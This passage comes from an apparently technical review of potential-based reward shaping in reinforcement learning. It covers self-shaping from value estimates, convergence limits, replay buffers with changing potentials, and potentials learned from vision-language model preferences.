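To test this, Khabibullaev and Dandekar added 1 to the potential of every non-terminal state, the kind of constant shift that Müller and Kudenko had studied. Standing still then earned a negative shaping reward. Two of ten runs still never learned, and the trained agents looped about as often as before (in 47 per cent of episodes, up from 41). The average learning curve was 0.32 lower than without shaping. The shift also weakened the signal at the goal, because it changed the shaping reward for the last step from +0.08 to about −0.92. The reward for waiting therefore does not explain the failures on its own.

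The result for constant potentials gives a reason to expect this. If the critic's last layer has a bias, adding 1 to the potential is equivalent to starting that bias 1 higher, apart from the effects of reward normalization. The critic can correct this change by adjusting the bias alone. The change gives the critic no information about the agent's position, so it could not have helped a critic that was unable to represent V − Φ.

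Khabibullaev and Dandekar suggest two possible causes of the failures, the critic's inability to locate the agent and the effect of shaping on reward normalization, but they tested neither. All ten path-based runs on the wall task learned with the larger view, which fits the first explanation. But all ten also learned on the lava task with the smaller view, where the critic had the same difficulty locating the agent. With two or three failures in ten runs, chance could account for much of the pattern.

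The experiments also used only two small tasks and one PPO configuration, which was not tuned separately for each condition. A more direct test would give the path length to the critic but not the actor, so that the critic could represent V − Φ. Adding the potential to the critic's output would not serve the same purpose, because without reward normalization, training that critic on the task's reward alone would be identical to shaping.

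## Potentials learned from value estimates, preferences and replayed experience

The neural networks in the previous section trained with potentials that a designer fixed in advance. Many recent methods instead learn the potential during training, often with a second network. Starting values cannot replace a learned potential, because the designer sets them before the agent has done anything, while the potential depends on what the agent experiences during the run. Two runs that begin identically soon have different potentials, and no single table of starting values can match both.

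### The agent's own value estimate as the potential

The optimal values V* would make a good potential, but the agent doesn't know them. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, use the agent's current estimate of them instead. If V(s) is the largest Q-value in state s, the potential is

Φ(s) = ηV(s)

where η sets the strength of the shaping. Substituting this into the usual update gives the error

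δ = r + γ(1 + η)V(s′) − ηV(s) − Q(s,a)

The values settle when the expected error is zero for every action, which means that

Q(s,a) = E[ r + γ(1 + η)V(s′) ] − ηV(s)

Taking the largest value over the actions and moving ηV(s) to the left-hand side gives

(1 + η)V(s) = max E[ r + γ(1 + η)V(s′) ]

This is the Bellman equation of the original task, with (1 + η)V in place of V*. Its only solution is V*, so V settles at V*/(1 + η). The Q-values settle at Q*(s,a) − ηV*(s)/(1 + η), and because the offset is the same for every action in a state, a greedy agent ends up with an optimal policy. The potential itself settles at ηV*/(1 + η). (The paper's theorem prints V*/(1 + η) for the potential, but its proof includes the factor η.)

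In the corridor, V* is 0.81 in A, 0.9 in B and 1 in C. With η = 1, the agent's state values settle at half of these. In A, the value of stepping right settles at 0.405 and the value of bumping into the wall at 0.324. The gap of 0.081 is the same as without shaping.

Adamczyk and colleagues reject the idea that starting the table with the final potential would produce the same learning, because Wiewiora's proof covers only fixed potentials. They also prove that no fixed potential reproduces their updates, since it would have to equal ηV after every update, and V keeps changing.

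The two learners differ from their first steps in the corridor. A table that starts with the final potential contains 0.405, 0.45 and 0.5, which rise towards the goal and affect exploration immediately. A self-shaped learner that starts with zeros has a potential of zero everywhere, so it receives no shaping reward until it has reached the goal once, and self-shaping cannot help it find that first reward.

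Once the agent has received a reward, self-shaping spreads it faster. With α = 0.1, the first arrival raises C's entry to 0.1. On a second straight run, B's entry rises to 0.1 × 0.9 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.018, compared with 0.009 without shaping, even though shaping halves B's final value.

For methods that learn one value per state, the effect has a simple description. Write W for (1 + η)V. The shaped update then becomes

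W(s) ← W(s) + α(1 + η)[ r + γW(s′) − W(s) ]

This is an ordinary unshaped learner whose learning rate and starting values are both 1 + η times as large. If the values start at zero, only the learning rate differs. Adamczyk and colleagues state the same result in terms of a smaller reward, r/(1 + η). A designer using such a method could therefore get the same effect by raising the learning rate α.

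The correspondence is not exact for Q-learning, because updating the value of an action that is not the best in its state leaves the potential unchanged. For a Sarsa-style update of a network, Adamczyk and colleagues find an extra term that they describe as regularization of the advantages. With a positive η, this term widens the gaps between actions, whereas regularization usually shrinks a quantity. The widening agrees with the final values, in which state values shrink by a factor of 1 + η while the gaps keep their full size.

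### How large η can be

Adamczyk and colleagues prove convergence for full updates, which replace every Q-value at once with its expected target. Take two tables whose entries differ by at most d. Their state values also differ by at most d. After a full update, the term −ηV(s) contributes at most |η|d to the difference between the tables, and the term γ(1 + η)V(s′) contributes at most γ|1 + η|d. The tables therefore move closer together whenever

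|η| + γ|1 + η| < 1

An update with this property is a contraction, and repeating it leads to the same final table from any start. For η between −1 and 0, the condition always holds if γ is below 1. For positive η, it becomes η + γ + γη < 1. The full range is therefore

−1 < η < (1 − γ)/(1 + γ)

which agrees with the paper. The upper limit is small, about 0.053 for γ = 0.9 and 0.005 for γ = 0.99.

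An example that is not in the paper shows that full updates can diverge just above this limit. Suppose states x and y each have only one action, which leads to the other state, and there are no rewards, so all correct values are zero. Let V(x) start at 1 and V(y) at −1. A full update changes V(x) to −γ(1 + η) − η, which is −1.09 for γ = 0.9 and η = 0.1, so the errors grow by 9 per cent with every update.

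With a learning rate of 0.1, however, V(x) moves only a tenth of the way to −1.09 and becomes 0.791, so the errors shrink. In this example, even η = 10 is stable with γ = 0.99 if the learning rate is below about 0.09. Small learning rates may explain why values of η far above the limit have worked in practice.

### Results in a grid and on Atari games

The tabular experiment used a 7 × 7 grid with sparse rewards and γ = 0.8, for which the upper limit on η is 0.11. Adamczyk and colleagues counted the full updates needed for the values to converge. The count kept falling as η rose beyond the limit, and at about three times the limit it was roughly 20 per cent lower than without shaping. The updates used the environment's known transition probabilities, so this result concerns how fast the values can be computed and provides no evidence about exploration.

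They then added self-shaping to DQN and trained it on 40 Atari games, with five runs of 10 million steps for each setting. They tried η = 0 and six values between 0.5 and 10. With γ = 0.99, the smallest nonzero value is about 100 times the limit, so the convergence proof does not cover the experiment.

For each game, they compared unshaped agents with agents that used the best of the six values of η. Shaping improved the score by more than 10 per cent in 21 games, and by more than 100 per cent in five of those. In six games, even the best value did worse than no shaping.

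Picking the best of six settings after seeing the scores biases the comparison in favour of shaping. If η had no effect, the unshaped agents would have the highest of the seven averages in only about one game in seven, or 5.7 of the 40. The low number of games in which shaping hurt is therefore not evidence that shaping is safe. The large gains are harder to attribute to selection, although the averages are noisy with five runs per setting.

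Across all the games, the median score rose from 45 to 60 per cent, on a scale where 100 per cent is human performance. Performance improved as η rose to about 2 and declined at higher values. Negative values of η, which the theorem allows, did worse than η = 10.

In tests with TD3, an actor-critic method for continuous actions, self-shaping helped agents swing up a pendulum. It improved performance slightly on a hopping robot, though possibly within the noise, and did not improve it significantly on a humanoid robot.

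### What a potential may depend on

The 2012 theorem's guarantee applies to a task whose state includes everything the potential depends on, such as the time, visit counts or the learner's own values. In a single-author review preprint, Bahrpeyma adds two harder cases. If the potential depends on the full history and no summary captures it, the guarantee applies only to policies that can use the full history. If the potential depends on information that did not exist when the agent acted, the theorem does not apply.

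Designers often fade out shaping by multiplying the shaping reward by a weight w that falls on a schedule. This breaks the telescoping sum because the weight changes between the agent's arrival in a state and its departure. If w falls from 1 to 0.99 while the agent is in a state with potential 3, the agent keeps 0.03, before discounting. Bahrpeyma points out that the weight has to be part of the potential, which makes the shaping reward γw′Φ(s′) − wΦ(s), where w′ is the weight on arrival in s′.

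Self-shaping depends on the learner's own values, so the 2012 theorem does not show that it preserves the optimal policies of the original task. Bahrpeyma nevertheless lists exact preservation as the typical guarantee for potentials of this kind. For tabular learning with small η, the convergence proof of Adamczyk and colleagues supports this guarantee because it derives the final Q-values directly, but there is no comparable proof for their neural networks.

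### Old transitions and new potentials

A replay buffer stores an agent's transitions so that it can learn from them later, often more than once. In the Atari experiments, the buffer held 100,000 transitions, and the program trained on 32 of them after every four steps. It therefore used each transition about eight times on average, and updated the network 25,000 times before the transition left the buffer. If the potential also changes during that time, the program needs a rule for computing the shaping rewards of stored transitions.

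Suppose the corridor's potentials are 1, 2 and 3 when the agent collects its experience, and then double to 2, 4 and 6. The goal keeps potential 0, and γ = 0.9. The table shows the shaping rewards when the program keeps the original reward, recomputes only the arrival term γΦ(s′) with the current potential, or recomputes both terms with the current potential.

| | Original reward | New arrival term only | Both terms new |
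|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.8 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| B to C | 0.7 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| C to goal | −3 | −3 | −6 |
| B back to A | −1.1 | −0.2 | −2.2 |
| Discounted sum, A straight to goal | −1 | 3.23 | −2 |
| Discounted sum, A to B and back forever | −1 | 12.7 | −2 |

Recomputing only the arrival term is the worst choice. It breaks the telescoping sum, so walking back and forth between A and B is worth 12.7, while walking to the goal is worth 3.23 plus a discounted task reward of 0.81, and an agent trained on these rewards would learn to loop. Recomputing only the arrival term corresponds to the case in Bahrpeyma's scheme where the potential uses information from after the move.

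Keeping the original rewards preserves the telescoping sum along the path the agent took. But a learner with a replay buffer trains on isolated transitions, whose rewards may have been computed with different potentials. If the step from A to B is recent and earns 1.6, while all the other transitions still have their original rewards, looping between A and B is worth 3.2. Walking to the goal is worth only 0.61, including the task reward. The problem lasts until the old transitions leave the buffer, and by then the potential may have changed again.

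Recomputing both terms applies the same potential function to every transition in the buffer. Until the next revision, the learner faces a task with a fixed potential, and the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell guarantees that this task has the same optimal policies as the unshaped one. Each revision creates a new task. As Bahrpeyma notes, the learner then works through a sequence of fixed-potential problems, and whether it converges is a separate question. Adamczyk and colleagues take this approach to its extreme by computing the shaping reward from the current network each time they form a training target.

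A program can also use each potential only once. In *PGPO*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026) train language-model agents on household and shopping tasks by having an agent attempt the same task several times. The potential of a situation is the average return of the attempts that passed through it. A useful step in a failed attempt can then earn credit if other attempts succeeded after reaching the same situation. The program estimates new potentials for each group of attempts, so none become outdated. Zheng and colleagues use the differences in potential to estimate which actions were better than average, without adding them to the reward, and do not claim policy invariance.

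### A potential from a vision-language model's preferences

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) obtains the potential from a vision-language model, a neural network that takes images and text as input. The agents control simulated robot arms in tasks such as opening a window, pressing a button or turning a kitchen knob. The program gives the model two images from the agent's experience and a one-sentence description of the goal, and prompts it to select the image that shows a state closer to the goal.

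A second network learns a score u for each image from these answers. It assumes that the model prefers image 1 to image 2 with probability

exp(u₁) / [ exp(u₁) + exp(u₂) ]

The potential is 0.9 times a sigmoid of the score, so it stays between 0 and 0.9. This keeps it below the reward of 1 for success, as their 2025 paper recommends. Terminal states have potential zero. Every 4,000 steps, the program collects 20 new answers, retrains the scoring network and recomputes the shaping rewards in the replay buffer. The agent learns with SAC, an actor-critic method that reuses old experience.

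Müller and Kudenko tested seven tasks, with five runs per method, and measured only the discounted task reward. Without shaping, many runs never reached the goal by chance and so learned nothing. Shaped agents learned faster than unshaped ones on every task, though only slightly on two of them. On the button-pressing task, they outperformed agents with a detailed handwritten reward. Adding the learned scores directly to the reward worked about as well as shaping on two tasks but interfered with learning on three others, where errors in the model's answers created misleading incentives.

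The answers were often wrong. On the four tabletop tasks, the model was right 48 to 59 per cent of the time, while always choosing the same image would score 49.5 per cent. It preferred the second image in at least 80 per cent of comparisons. On the three kitchen tasks, a different model was right 60 to 75 per cent of the time. Gains were slight only on the two tasks where accuracy was no better than chance.

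In another experiment, on opening a door, Müller and Kudenko replaced the model with artificial answers of a chosen accuracy and did 20 runs per setting. Agents learned faster when the answers were more accurate. But even agents given only wrong answers eventually outperformed unshaped agents, after doing worse at first. Müller and Kudenko suggest that any shaping may have improved exploration. Some of the benefit in the main experiment may therefore have come from extra exploration rather than the model's knowledge of the task. The comparison with unshaped agents has another weakness, since those agents had a replay buffer five times as large.

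Müller and Kudenko cite the 2012 theorem for changing potentials to support their claim that their method preserves the optimal policies. Bahrpeyma declines to confirm the claim because their paper does not specify how the method recomputes stored rewards. If the method replaces only the arrival term, the sum no longer telescopes. If it replaces both terms, the theorem for fixed potentials applies after each revision, but the 2012 theorem does not cover the process.

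The published algorithm very probably recomputes both terms. It stores each transition with its total shaped reward but doesn't store the potentials. Replacing only the arrival term would require the old potential of the state the agent left, which the program no longer has after it retrains the scoring network. The paper also defines the shaping reward with a single potential and says that the recomputed rewards use the latest version of that potential.

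On this reading, the worse of Bahrpeyma's two possibilities does not arise. Shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged at every stage of training, though not for the reason Müller and Kudenko give. The agent may still fail to find an optimal policy. If the potential settles, as it plausibly does because each batch of 20 answers is a shrinking share of the total, the agent then has an ordinary fixed-potential task. But Müller and Kudenko do not prove that the potential settles or that the agent converges, and they acknowledge that frequent changes in the shaping rewards "may hinder convergence".

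### Moving targets

Recomputing every stored reward makes the buffer consistent, but the network's outputs still reflect the old potential. The correct shaped values are Q* − Φ, so when the potential changes from Φ_old to Φ_new, the network has to change its output in every state by Φ_old − Φ_new, even if it had already learned the task perfectly. By the earlier argument for tables, each change in potential has the same effect as adding that change to an unshaped learner's values.

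A replay buffer makes the correction easier in one respect, because the network can relearn its values from stored transitions without the agent having to revisit every state. How long this takes depends on how the change varies across states. A network can absorb a constant shift by adjusting the biases of its last layer, but a change that differs from state to state requires altering many weights, which can disturb values that were correct.

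The size of the revisions also matters. Müller and Kudenko's potentials never exceed 0.9, while an agent that holds an object in its goal position earns 1 per step, a discounted return of up to about 100 with γ = 0.99. Revisions of the potential are therefore small compared with the agent's values once it has learned to succeed. Before its first success, however, differences in potential are the only signal it has.

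In self-shaping, the potential is comparable in size to the values. With η = 2, raising V(s) by 0.1 immediately lowers the next target for the same state by 0.2. This feedback can stabilize or destabilize learning, depending on how quickly the potential responds.

Bahrpeyma offers two safeguards as design suggestions rather than established solutions: updating the potential less often than the values, and computing it from a target network. A target network is an infrequently refreshed copy of the value network, and DQN already uses one to keep its training targets steady.

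Adamczyk and colleagues had already tried computing the potential from a target network, which they expected to stabilize it, but shaping improved performance only when they used the latest network. A simple case suggests a reason, which their paper does not discuss. Suppose a state has one action, which ends the episode with a reward of 1, and let η = 2. The target is 1 − 2V, and the correct shaped value is 1/3. If the program uses the latest V and makes small updates, V rises smoothly to 1/3. If it uses a frozen copy and trains fully between refreshes, V goes from 0 to 1, then to −1, 3 and −5. A real network moves only part of the way between refreshes, so the oscillation would be milder.

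This result is evidence against using a lagging copy for self-shaping, where the potential and the values are the same quantity. It is weaker evidence about potentials that come from another source. Müller and Kudenko kept theirs constant for 4,000 steps at a time but did not compare this interval with others. They did vary the number of answers per batch, and found that five did worst while 10, 20 and 40 performed about equally well. Neither set of experiments isolates the effect of updating the potential less often.

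Müller and Kudenko suggest designing agents that account for changing shaping rewards, but an agent can only do this to a limited extent without losing the benefit. Suppose a program corrects the network's output at every revision by adding Φ_old − Φ_new. The network then has nothing to relearn. But after k revisions its shaped values are Q_θ + Φ₀ − Φ_k, where Φ₀ is the first potential and Φ_k the current one, and the error becomes

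r + γΦ₀(s′) − Φ₀(s) + γ max Q_θ(s′,a′) − Q_θ(s,a)

Every later potential cancels out, so the network learns exactly as if the potential had never changed from its first version. Whatever the program has since learned about the task has no effect on the agent. If the Q-values were stored in a table instead of a network, Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping and initial Q-values would hold again.
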